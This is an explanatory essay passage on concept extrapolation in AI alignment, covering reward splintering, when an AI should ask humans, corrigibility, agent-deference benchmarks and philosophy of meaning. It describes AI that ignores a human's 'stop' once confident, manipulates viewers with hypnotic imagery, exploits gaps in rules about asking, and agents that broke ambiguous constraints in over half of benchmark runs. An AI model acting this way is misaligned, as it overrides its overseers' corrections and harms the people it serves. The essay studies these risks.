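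A programmer could put the same knowledge in by hand. Armstrong compared this to a clickbait filter that penalizes articles that are lists. Whoever writes that rule has made a value judgement, perhaps without noticing. A rule against values that reverse for no reason would likewise encode something people believe about their values, and researchers could test whether it worked. When Filan asked how to write such a rule as code, Armstrong suggested scoring every candidate on simplicity, on not reversing at random and on agreement with estimated meta-preferences, then looking for the best overall score.

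Armstrong compared the difficulty to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Filan answered that people handle induction with a prior, probabilities held before seeing the evidence, so Armstrong seemed to be proposing a prior over concepts. Armstrong didn't dispute this, and named complexity as one source for the prior. Another was that no other part of human values suddenly inverts, so it would be more surprising if one part did.

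Filan's conclusion is right, but needing a prior isn't a defect specific to concept extrapolation. Any system that learns from examples needs one, as Nelson Goodman's "grue" shows for ordinary predictions. The objection does show that a conservative rule can't substitute for knowing which candidates are reasonable. That knowledge matters most when the rule takes the minimum across candidates, because a single absurd candidate can then stop the system from acting.

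Armstrong also conceded that conservative combination is "more a placeholder than a full method". It can handle a candidate that is merely irrelevant, such as a reward for making paperclips alongside one for human flourishing, because an AI with enough resources can provide more of both. But the method fails when values are strictly opposed, such as a reward for extreme suffering and one for human happiness.

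Candidates can be opposed without either being absurd. *When Goodharting is optimal* contrasts keeping people happy with negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. On that view, a world with no people could be better than a world full of mostly happy ones. Some philosophers take the view seriously, so an AI couldn't dismiss it as easily as a goal that depends on the blockchain.

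## Asking humans and deferring to them

An AI that can't find a compromise between making people happy and eliminating suffering could ask someone which to pursue. But questions take people's time and delay the work, so the AI has to decide which ones are worth asking.

### When a question is worth its price

A question is worth considering if the AI's candidate rewards disagree, the disagreement affects what the AI should do, and the answer could distinguish the candidates. Armstrong's post *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* gives the example of an AI that asks, "Shall I move six cm to the right?" The question is usually a pointless formality, but it matters a great deal if a cat is trapped between the AI and the wall.

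One can put a number on this. Let $R_i(a)$ be the score of option $a$ on candidate $i$, which has probability $p_i$. A fully reliable answer is worth

$$V=\sum_i p_i\max_a R_i(a)-\max_a\sum_i p_i R_i(a)$$

The first term is the AI's expected score if it learns the right candidate before choosing, and the second is its best expected score if it has to choose without knowing. Armstrong's 2021 measure of how badly a reward has splintered is the difference between the two, so it equals how much a reliable answer would raise the AI's expected score.

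In the earlier example, options A, B and C score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on the two candidates. Suppose the AI maximises the average and loses 2 points for each question it asks.

| Probability of the first candidate | Chance that the answer is right | Expected score without asking | Expected score after asking | Value of the answer | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
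| 90% | 100% | 9 | 10 | 1 | No |
| 50% | 80% | 5 | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| 90% | 80% | 9 | 9 | 0 | No |

In the last row, the answer is worthless because it can't change what the AI does. Even if the person names the second candidate, the first is still about 69% likely, so the AI picks A anyway. An answer would also be worthless if a fourth option scored 10 on both candidates, however differently the candidates scored A and B.

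The penalty for asking has to be on the same scale as the rewards, so the problem of units comes up again. If the second candidate's scores were a tenth as high, the answer in the first row would be worth only 0.5 and the AI wouldn't ask. The rule for combining candidates matters too. An AI that maximises the minimum would accept a penalty of up to 6 for a reliable answer, because the answer would raise its guaranteed score from 4 to 10. An answer is also worth more if the AI can reuse it, as the CoinRun agent did when it applied one bit of information to 50,000 levels.

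Researchers in active reward learning already choose questions in roughly this way. They treat the reward as unknown and have the AI ask whatever will tell it most about the reward. Armstrong's approach again differs mainly in placing the uncertainty in the features. In the factory, his AI would have nothing to ask while every red object was a smooth cube. It would ask about the first furred rube, and might have to ask again if it discovered that some rubes contain vanadium. He added that a more rigorous analysis would allow for such future splintering. A question that settles several later cases could then be worth asking even if its answer matters little today.

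### Preferences nobody has stated and preferences nobody has

The calculation assumes that the person has an answer. Armstrong gives an example where they do, in which a robot has to put one Lego block on top of another but flips the block over instead. Anyone watching can see that this doesn't count. The preference already existed, but nobody had described it in enough detail, so asking would have helped.

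Suppose the AI asks whether someone with no continuity of experience or sense of identity can be happy. Armstrong thinks this question has no answer yet, because people's concept of happiness has never had to cover such a case, so they will have to choose an answer rather than discover one. He doesn't think every strange case is open, though, and is confident that statues of happy people shouldn't count as happy.

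Open questions are hard to recognise because people will usually answer them anyway. One warning sign is an answer that depends on the wording. Armstrong told AXRP that people's feelings about equality depend so much on the situation that the right story can make almost any behaviour look fair or unfair. An answer obtained that way reflects the story more than the person's values. The AI may still have good reason to ask, so that the people affected can make the choice, but it shouldn't treat their reply as a measurement of something they already believed.

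A powerful AI makes this harder because it can offer people futures unlike anything they have judged before. Their judgement is unreliable that far from their experience, just as a classifier's is when it is given its first white cat. Armstrong has written about "siren worlds", futures that look wonderful to anyone who inspects them but are terrible. A person shown one would sincerely approve it, and asking more people wouldn't help if they all found the same things attractive.

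### Can an AI ask safely before it knows what people value?

Rohin Shah suggested that an AI may not need to extrapolate values. It could present the options and their consequences informatively and let people decide. If their answer depended on how the AI phrased the question, the AI would ask them how to phrase it.

Armstrong replied that asking humans is powerful but safe only if the AI already means well. A malevolent AI would look for gaps in the rules about asking. Even an AI that cared only about following those rules might fill the universe with pseudo-humans that constantly gave it feedback. An AI also has to know which questions matter to people, how to phrase them without manipulating anyone, and what the replies reveal about people's values. This is much easier for an AI that already knows how people would extend their values.

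He made a similar objection to a proposal by Steven Byrnes, in which the AI does only what typical people would consider good and otherwise does nothing. Such an AI might make an ordinary-looking video to persuade someone of a reasonable plan, but choose a colour scheme that happened to hypnotise that particular viewer. Byrnes answered that this assumes an AI trained to get good marks from human judges. His AI would instead learn the concept of being helpful and following norms, then check its whole plan, as it understands it, against that concept, including the hypnotic colours. This version avoids the objection but relies on concept extrapolation, because the AI must apply "helpful" correctly to plans no person has ever made.

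A commenter defended asking with an analogy. Alice can help Bob without knowing his extrapolated preferences, and she could probably help an alien too, making some mistakes but no catastrophic ones. Armstrong doubted the claim about the alien, since without a theory of its mind Alice would only be projecting human assumptions onto its behaviour. The commenter replied that Alice would learn the theory first and be very conservative until she had. This seems a good answer if Alice already wants to help, but Armstrong's stronger point is that a rule about asking can't make an AI want to help. He also allowed that other methods might make the AI well-motivated enough to ask, and that the answers might then improve its grasp of human values.

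Because of these doubts, he objects when people assume that concept extrapolation relies on human feedback to resolve ambiguity. He told AXRP that asking a human is a "practical stopgap for current systems" and "ultimately not going to work". Asking suits AIs that are much less intelligent than the people answering. He would have more capable AIs act conservatively or use an idealised version of human feedback, which they would have to extrapolate from actual feedback.

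The misreading is understandable, because a person makes the final choice in both the company's description of its benchmark and its main CoinRun result. But *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session from March 2022, describes the company's goal as solving how to extrapolate values from one context to another. The distinction matters to anyone inclined to dismiss the programme as merely asking for more labels.

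### Corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, for example by letting people change its goal or switch it off. An agent with a fixed goal isn't naturally corrigible. It would stop pursuing that goal if someone replaced it, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

Armstrong told AXRP that corrigibility is a concept to extrapolate. People know from human examples what a well-intentioned assistant is like, and the task is to extend that concept to an assistant more capable than any human. He thinks this is quite different from the usual way of making an agent corrigible, which is to replace one goal with another while trying to avoid the bad effects. He says some of these approaches don't fit Bayesian reasoning, including his own earlier "indifference" methods, which try to stop an agent caring whether its goal changes.

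Suppose a sorting AI has been counting red objects, and a person tells it that shape is what matters. If this replaces the AI's goal of finding red objects with one of finding cubes, the AI had a reason to avoid the conversation. If it extends the goal, the AI has always wanted whatever the labels meant and has now learned more about that, so it has a reason to welcome the conversation. Armstrong wants every change in an AI's values to extend them in this way, so that someone looking back could describe the AI as an agent updating on evidence, even if it started without a suitable prior. They could also judge human feedback to have been reliable whenever it pointed towards the values the AI ended up with.

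But if people's answers are only evidence, other evidence can outweigh them. In the last row of the table, the AI is 90% sure of its own interpretation and thinks the person is right 80% of the time, so it does the same thing whatever the person says. If it ignores the person in this way when they say "stop", it is the opposite of corrigible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal has a similar weakness. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he argues that AI systems will stay safe because they are uncertain about our preferences and need our guidance. But an AI will look to us less as it becomes more confident, even if its confidence is misplaced.

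Armstrong could reply that a well-intentioned assistant stops when told to, even if it disagrees, so an AI that had extrapolated the concept of such an assistant correctly would stop too. However, the AI's deference would then depend on the extrapolation it was supposed to check.

### Asking a mentor

Researchers have tested simpler forms of deference in which an agent hands a decision to an expert. Trinh and colleagues trained one agent in CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and a second agent, standing in for a human supervisor, with the coin in random places. They then put the first agent in 1,000 levels with moved coins and let it ask the second which move to make next.

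They tried seven triggers for asking. Five were based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action, and two on a detector for unusual observations, applied either to the image or to the agent's internal representation of it. The agent did better with help than without, whichever trigger it used. But asking at random moments worked significantly better than the five uncertainty triggers, and about as well as the other two.

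The uncertain agents mostly asked for help after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin there. They rarely asked when they passed the coin, which was when they needed help. One would expect this from an agent whose only goal is "go right", because that goal is clear until the agent reaches the wall. An agent that was also considering "get the coin" would have had a reason to ask earlier.

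Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training two further systems in the test levels to decide when to ask, though this wouldn't normally be an option in practice. Both did far better than every other trigger. The one that was given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other was given only the agent's internal representation, and asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), because it had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for a demanding version of this problem, where the agent never interacts with the expert in training and has to handle new conditions at the same time.

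Asking late is worst when a mistake is irreversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can either act or ask a mentor at each step. Its aim is to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance that action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened so far. Because these chances multiply, small risks compound quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

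Plaut and colleagues first prove that in some cases an agent must either constantly ask its mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Situations may fall into a great many groups, and an answer about one group may reveal nothing about the others. An agent that seldom asks then has to guess in most groups.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn when mistakes are recoverable. It can then follow its best guess at that policy. It occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve the guess, and also asks whenever its situation is too different from any in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. As the number of steps $T$ grows, the agent becomes almost as safe as its mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

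That share may fall very slowly. Plaut and colleagues' upper limit on it, leaving out constants and logarithms, is $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. After a million steps, this expression equals 0.1 for one dimension and 0.72 for ten. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same basic rule, to act in familiar states and ask in others, to settings where the agent's actions can permanently change its surroundings.

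The guarantee assumes that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. This assumption may fail when a model splinters. A smiling face marked HAPPY and the same face marked SAD are very similar pictures, but the right answers may be opposite. The agent needs a measure of similarity that places them far apart, and designers would have trouble supplying one unless they already knew that the lettering might matter. The theory also assumes that the mentor always has an answer, and the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor, so it offers no protection if the mentor doesn't know the right answer either.

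### Language models with incomplete instructions

Language-model agents can ask questions in ordinary words, and several groups tested in 2026 whether they do. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from complete instructions for long tasks, producing 285 incomplete versions. They prioritized details that were critical to the task and hard to guess, which are roughly the ones most worth asking about. In some runs, the agent could question another language model that played the user and knew what was missing.

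Claude Opus 4.5 was tested on a set of tasks that it could always complete when given all the information. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. With one piece of information missing, Claude succeeded on 60.5% of tasks, or 73.7% when it could ask questions. With two pieces missing, it succeeded on 38.7%, or 80.6% when it could ask. The drops are larger than they would be for random omissions, because Pu and colleagues deliberately included many versions on which agents had failed.

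Vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase like "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, but when the researchers deleted the detail, agents sometimes noticed that something was missing.

Models differ greatly in how readily they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions with each of three models on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, GPT-5.2 first asked on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% of the way through. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work on the wrong assumption. Pu and colleagues point out that frequent questions also interrupt people, delay the work and wear down trust. They judged that GPT-5.2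 asked too much and the Gemini models too little.

The largest of these tests, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used somewhat newer models. It combined five models with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. It ran every combination three times on 48 tasks, each in seven versions, for 20,160 runs in total. One version of each task was complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (what the agent may do or access) were ambiguous or missing.

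| Version of the task | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Estimated gain in "did both" from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
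| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 3.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues had to estimate the gain from asking. For runs in which an agent asked something, they substituted the results that the same model and harness had achieved with complete instructions. This probably overestimates the gain, since a real answer might leave out something the agent needed.

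The zero for missing constraints is harsh, because nobody had told the agents about the rules they broke. The result for ambiguous constraints is more worrying. The agents had some indication that there were limits, but they broke them in more than half of the runs and rarely asked. An unclear constraint doesn't stop an agent from finishing, as an unclear goal often does. Similarly, the CoinRun agents asked for help only once they had reached the wall. Both results suggest that agents ask more when they are stuck than when they are unsure what someone wants.

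How often an agent asks depends on its harness as well as its model. With a harness called NullClaw, agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs on average, compared with 8.5–10.7% for the other three harnesses. Developers can therefore probably change this behaviour a good deal without retraining the model.

In all three tests, the researchers started from complete instructions, so the right answer existed. None tested what an agent does when it asks about a preference the user doesn't have. The closest case may be in Pu and colleagues' test, where the simulated user told the agent to use its best judgement if it asked about anything other than the missing information.

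## Whether a concept has a correct extrapolation

Adoption and remarriage aside, a child's mother used to be the one woman who produced the egg, carried the foetus and raised the child. Egg donation and surrogacy can now divide these roles among three women. As Shapiro and Roberts report in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), the philosopher Simon Blackburn thinks it is pointless to ask which of them is the "real" mother, because the word isn't suited to the new circumstances. An AI instructed to send such a child home to its mother couldn't determine which woman was meant by studying the word more closely.

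Other concepts may be different. When people learned to tell gold from fool's gold, they didn't feel free to choose which of the two was gold. A concept has a correct extrapolation to a new case if everything people have said and done with the word, together with all the other facts about the world, determines whether the word applies. This can be true even if nobody knows the answer yet. Otherwise, people can only choose whether to apply the word.

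Some philosophers hold that nature determines how a concept applies to new cases. Others think that many concepts were already indeterminate in those cases, or that extending a concept is a decision, for which people can have better or worse reasons. The last two views are compatible, since someone who finds a concept indeterminate still has to decide how to apply it.

### How little the examples determine

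In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue" to show that past cases alone can't justify one way of continuing over another. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, such as the start of 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but they make different predictions about an emerald first examined in 2031.

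Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition does not make it more artificial than green. He defined "bleen" by swapping the colours in the definition of "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", and would think green was the artificial one. Goodman concluded that people are entitled to project "green" into the future because it is entrenched, meaning that they have often used it in successful predictions.

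The puzzle explains why Armstrong had to restrict his definition to natural refactorings, and Filan's blockchain objection is a version of it. But it doesn't show that "green" lacks a definite meaning. Goodman takes for granted that a green emerald found in 2031 would be green and not grue. He is asking which generalisation to believe. A teacher could have a definite concept and still be unable to convey it by examples alone.

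Saul Kripke raised a doubt about the teacher too, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If so, she should have answered 5. Kripke asks what fact about her makes the sceptic wrong, and rejects each candidate:

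- Her past answers fit both functions.
- She may have learned a rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" so that it means something different for heaps of 57 or more, and can do the same to any rule she uses to explain "count".
- She is disposed to answer 125. But her dispositions run out, since some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. She is also disposed to make mistakes, so what she would answer can't define what she ought to answer.
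- An image or feeling in her mind would need a further rule for applying it.
- Plus is simpler than quus. But simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about a fact, and the sceptic denies that there is one.

Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she means addition by "plus". In the solution Kripke describes, a community counts her as meaning addition as long as her answers agree with its own often enough.

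The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an argument that the meanings and references of terms are not determinate. The argument is too general to explain why "happiness" is harder to extend than "plus". If it worked, it would apply even to mathematics, which Franklin and colleagues exempt from splintering. It also gives no one a reason to answer 5. The appeal to a community still helps distinguish between concepts, because people who have learned addition nearly all apply it to new cases in the same way, while people who have learned "happy" may disagree about someone who can't form new memories.

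### When nature supplies the answer

Putnam (1973) argued that the concept in someone's head doesn't fix what a word applies to. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about what they both called "water", but according to Putnam they were talking about different liquids. A bucket of XYZ on Earth would have had all the familiar properties of water without being water, although nobody in 1750 could have found this out. On this view, "water" had a correct extrapolation before anyone could discover it.

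David Lewis gave a more general account in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he held that any set of actual and possible things corresponds to a property, so there is a property for the green things, one for the grue things and one for any random collection. But he thought some properties are more natural than others. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would call much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

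On the usual reading of Lewis, a word means whichever property best combines naturalness and fit with how people use the word. Green and grue fit past use of "green" equally well, so the word means green because green is more natural. For the same reason, "plus" means plus rather than quus. This is the strongest argument that concepts have correct extrapolations, because it answers both Goodman and Kripke and explains how people can discover that they have been misapplying a word.

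This approach requires naturalness to be objective, and Dorr and Hawthorne report that some philosophers regard talk of naturalness as a grave turn for the worse. It also has difficulty with the concepts that people put into goals. A definition of happiness in terms of charge and other basic properties would be enormously long, but so would the definitions of many bad rivals. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* considers several ways around this, including a "parochial" standard for which meanings are eligible. Such a standard could rescue many correct answers, but they would be correct by the interpreter's standards.

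A concept can also have several equally natural extrapolations. Producing an egg, carrying a foetus and raising a child all seem reasonable criteria for being a mother, and none is obviously more natural than the others. Shapiro and Roberts add that classification depends on its purpose. Neither a cook who groups tomatoes with lettuce nor a biologist who groups them with oranges is mistaken.

Even if one extrapolation of a concept were clearly the most natural, that might not settle what an AI should do. Suppose psychologists found that a single brain state lay behind nearly everything people call happiness, and that a drug could produce it in someone who was barely awake. The word "happiness" might refer to that state, but people could still reasonably refuse to let an AI maximise it. Naturalness bears directly only on what the word means, not on what people should want.

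### Newton's "mass"

Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there can be no fact about which property a word denotes, even in physics, where natural properties ought to be easiest to find. His example was whether Newton's word "mass" denoted rest mass, which doesn't depend on a body's speed, or relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Special relativity distinguishes the two. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg at 60% of the speed of light. For an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton had no reason to separate them.

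| Claim in Newton's physics | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass doesn't depend on its speed | True | False |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| Both of the claims above | False | False |
| Speeding up a body in a given way takes more force if its mass is greater | True | True |

Each choice keeps one of Newton's central beliefs true but makes another false, and Field found nothing in Newton's use of the word to favour either choice. He concluded that "mass" partially denoted both quantities. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. Newton could therefore say many true things using "mass" even though the word was indeterminate. In the table, the last claim is true, the third is false, and the first two have no truth value.

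The example counts against what Armstrong said about physics on AXRP. Asked if there had been many ways to carry energy and inertial mass over into relativity, he answered, "No, not really." He later added that physicists might have discarded some alternatives along the way, which seems to have happened with mass. Modern physicists usually use "mass" to mean rest mass, which makes it look as if the older concept only ever had one possible successor.

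Field's conclusion may not carry over to most other terms. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, agrees that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions help to define its terms, but argues that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate. "Mass" could then be an exception. Kuhn pointed to a different obstacle. Two successive theories may have no common language into which both fully translate, in which case it may be that neither modern quantity captures what Newton meant. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* examines Kuhn's dispute with Putnam and concludes that the reference of such terms can change, but that nobody has conclusively shown that a change of theory changes it.

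Field returned to the example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, where he suggests that future physicists may find distinctions we miss, so that our own terms are indeterminate in ways we can't yet notice. The philosopher Steve Leeds accepts that the terms of earlier theories can be indeterminate, but not that our own can. He holds that in our own language there is little more to say about what "mass" refers to than that it refers to mass. This objection would not help people much if their AI had a much better model of the world than they did. The AI would see their word "happiness" as we see Newton's "mass", and Leeds allows that a term seen from that position can be indeterminate.

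### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts are unfinished, a feature he called open texture. A word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann asked what people should say if something that seemed to be a cat grew to a gigantic size, or could come back to life after dying. He also imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation.

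Waismann distinguished this from vagueness, which people can reduce by drawing a line. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing that a man is tall if his height is at least 1.835 m. Nobody can close the gaps in "gold" by drawing a line in advance, because nobody knows where the gaps will appear.

A follower of Putnam can reply that gold is the element with atomic number 79, whatever radiation it gives off. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the theory behind this reply, but note that it works only in worlds sufficiently like ours. It is also unclear what makes a word a natural-kind term, and lawyers, cooks and parents use words for nonscientific purposes.

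*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a more damaging criticism, that Waismann fails to separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. His reviving cat mixes the two, because biologists could examine it and their findings might settle whether it was a cat. Blackburn's three mothers are a better example because the question of which woman is the mother can remain open even when everyone knows all the facts about the egg, the pregnancy and the upbringing.

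Shapiro and Roberts suggest that open texture often shows when a word's normal use assumes something that stops being true, such as that one woman fills all three roles. This is very close to splintering. Ogleznev (2023), in *Friedrich Waismann’s Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, goes further, arguing that open texture belongs to the concept itself and isn't only a result of unforeseen events. If so, an AI would have reason to treat its goal as incomplete even if it had met only ordinary cases.

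### Making a decision

Shapiro and Roberts describe several ways people respond when a word's existing meaning doesn't settle new cases. The community can decide whether the word applies. The word can acquire two meanings, or start to depend on context. People can coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Franklin and colleagues point out that parliaments do much of this formally, by clarifying concepts in law when new situations arise.

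These decisions can be better or worse. A doctor asking about inherited disease needs the woman who produced the egg. A surgeon who wants consent to operate during the pregnancy needs the woman carrying the foetus, and a school that wants a form signed probably needs whoever is raising the child. A rule that made the school track down the egg donor would be bad, even though it doesn't contradict any fact about the word "mother".

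But the purposes behind such judgements involve further concepts, such as harm, consent and a child's interests, which can themselves splinter. Armstrong accepted this on AXRP, saying that extrapolating a concept "well" is itself a judgement based on people's values, which also have to be extrapolated. People may still be able to repair a failed concept if the others remain clear. "Consent", for example, stayed clear enough to help people extrapolate "mother". A powerful AI might change so much at once that few of the standards people would use to judge its choices remained clear.

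Sometimes people can also avoid the decision. Armstrong thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear, and some of the biggest fights are about embryos and fetuses, where it isn't. He suggests that the concept would be harder to apply if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, because they might not value some of the things we do. People could draw the boundary widely to deal with such cases, or decide not to create them. Likewise, an AI could sometimes protect a concept by leaving the world in a state where the concept's features still occur together.

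### One heir, several or none

Armstrong's answer varies by concept. He thinks temperature extrapolates directly to two concepts, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of warmth. But he told AXRP that the ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real extrapolation in modern physics, though the prediction that a rock will sink in a pond survived. Filan objected that he himself still talks about air and fire, and that everyone agrees about which things around him are air. Both seem right, since people kept the everyday categories but abandoned the theory of elements. How many extrapolations a concept has depends on what one wants to keep using it for.

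Armstrong leaves undecided whether the being without a continuous identity is happy, but he excludes the statues and is confident that happiness doesn't require being carbon-based. Field's treatment of "mass" shows that these positions are consistent. If every acceptable way of extending "happy" excludes statues, it is true that statues aren't happy, even if those extensions disagree about the being without a continuous identity. But someone still has to decide which extensions are acceptable, and a smiling statue does have one of the usual signs of happiness.

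The strength of someone's feelings is a poor guide to whether their concept is determinate. Armstrong uses the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who is also a Yugoslav nationalist. This person may care deeply about both Croatia and Yugoslavia without ever having had to rank them. When Croatia left Yugoslavia in 1991, the two loyalties conflicted, and the person's earlier devotion to both may not have determined which should come first.

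### Honour

Armstrong's best historical example is honour. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had built an AI and that Homer had given it the goal of increasing people's honour. The word has since covered reputation, keeping one's word, vengeance, chastity, precedence, and nobility of soul. Armstrong notes that even strongly honour-based cultures disagreed about what honour involved, although most of their members would have felt sure it was a single, well-defined thing.

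A soldier who reports a massacre by his own unit acts with integrity but loses his reputation among his comrades. Whether he has gained or lost honour depends on which of the two the word means. A defender of natural properties might say that the old word really referred to social status, since status occurs in every society and can be studied scientifically. But an AI that took this as the correct extrapolation would try to raise people's status, which is hard to do for everyone at once, and it would count the soldier's report as a loss.

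Many people today would prefer integrity as the successor to the concept of honour. Homer probably would not have agreed. In the *Iliad*, Achilles withdraws from the war because Agamemnon has publicly taken his prize, and a clear conscience would not have made up for that loss. People today may therefore accept an extrapolation that the concept's early users would have rejected.

Armstrong asks how one should have advised Homer to define the goal. He rules out telling Homer to use modern concepts, because those will splinter too. Sensible advice might have been to list the things that usually went with honour and say which Homer would give up first if they conflicted. This would have helped with conflicts he could imagine. For conflicts he couldn't imagine, the AI would have needed a way to let later people decide, and Homer might not have liked what they decided.

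### From "all men are created equal" to votes for women

Armstrong's favourite example of successful extrapolation is the path from the American Declaration of Independence to votes for women. He told AXRP that there may be a "huge contradiction" between what the Declaration's writers intended and the result, but that a relatively straight line connects the two. If this was a genuine extrapolation, it should be visible from the starting point as well as from the end.

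To some extent, people in 1776 could foresee how the right to vote might be extended. In May of that year, a few weeks before the Declaration of Independence, John Adams warned in a letter that if the property requirement for voting were relaxed, women would demand a vote, and so would boys from 12 to 21 and men without a farthing. In Armstrong's terms, Adams had generated the right candidate extrapolation 144 years before the US Constitution guaranteed women the vote. In 1848, campaigners at Seneca Falls made the argument explicit by rewriting the Declaration's "all men are created equal" as "all men and women are created equal".

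But Adams had listed several candidates, and the sentence about equality doesn't settle which of them should vote. Men without property got the vote, and so did women, but 12-year-olds still don't have it. The vote didn't expand steadily, either. New Jersey let some women with property vote after 1776, then took the right away in 1807. Other values of the time weighed against expanding the vote. Armstrong also imagines a Victorian AI with the goal of protecting women, and opponents of women's suffrage often argued that women needed protection from politics. If they had won, people today might see an all-male electorate as the natural extension of chivalry.

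The example supports Armstrong's claim that people can produce good candidates in advance. It is much weaker evidence that they can identify the right one, because the outcome helped form the values of the people who call it a success. Armstrong partly concedes this when he discusses legal equality, which he describes as a construction that distilled some human feelings about fairness and left out others. He says that if people discarded the concept and rebuilt it from those feelings, they might end up with something quite different.

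### The natural-abstractions view

The main dissent within alignment research is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world makes some summaries much more useful than others, so many kinds of mind, including humans and AIs, will learn roughly the same concepts. For example, someone predicting how a balloon will behave needs the temperature and pressure of the gas but has almost no use for the position of each molecule.

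Wentworth and David Lorell have made part of this precise. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be parts of the world and $\Lambda$ a summary of what they have in common. The first condition is that, given the summary, the parts carry no further information about one another:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid\Lambda)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda)$$

The second condition is that one can recover the summary almost exactly even if any one part is missing. For example, 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias are independent once the bias is known, and any 999 of them are enough to estimate it well. If two agents make the same predictions about the parts, and each has a summary that meets both conditions, the two summaries contain approximately the same information.

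This challenges the claim by Franklin and colleagues that nothing more fundamental underlies the correlated features of a human concept. In Wentworth's view, the features correlate because something connects them, and the concept refers to whatever connects them. If smiles, survey answers and brain chemistry all reflect one mental state, an AI has good reason to keep tracking that state when someone's face muscles freeze. The hypothesis would also support Armstrong's conjecture that "make people happy" ranks close behind "make videos of happy people" for an AI with a good world model.

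The result helps less when the connection itself fails, because it assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and splintering changes what one should predict. Before egg donation and surrogacy, "mother" was an excellent summary of who supplied the egg, who gave birth and who raised the child. Now those facts need three separate summaries, and the mathematics doesn't identify which is the real successor. Agreement between learners isn't enough either. The four networks trained on stacked digits and photographs all relied on the digit, which would not have helped a trainer who cared about the photograph.

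### What follows for the method

If nature fixes what a concept covers, then extrapolating the concept is discovery. A better world model should help, and a very capable AI might know what "happiness" covers better than people do. As the drug example shows, people would need to check that they still wanted happiness in that sense.

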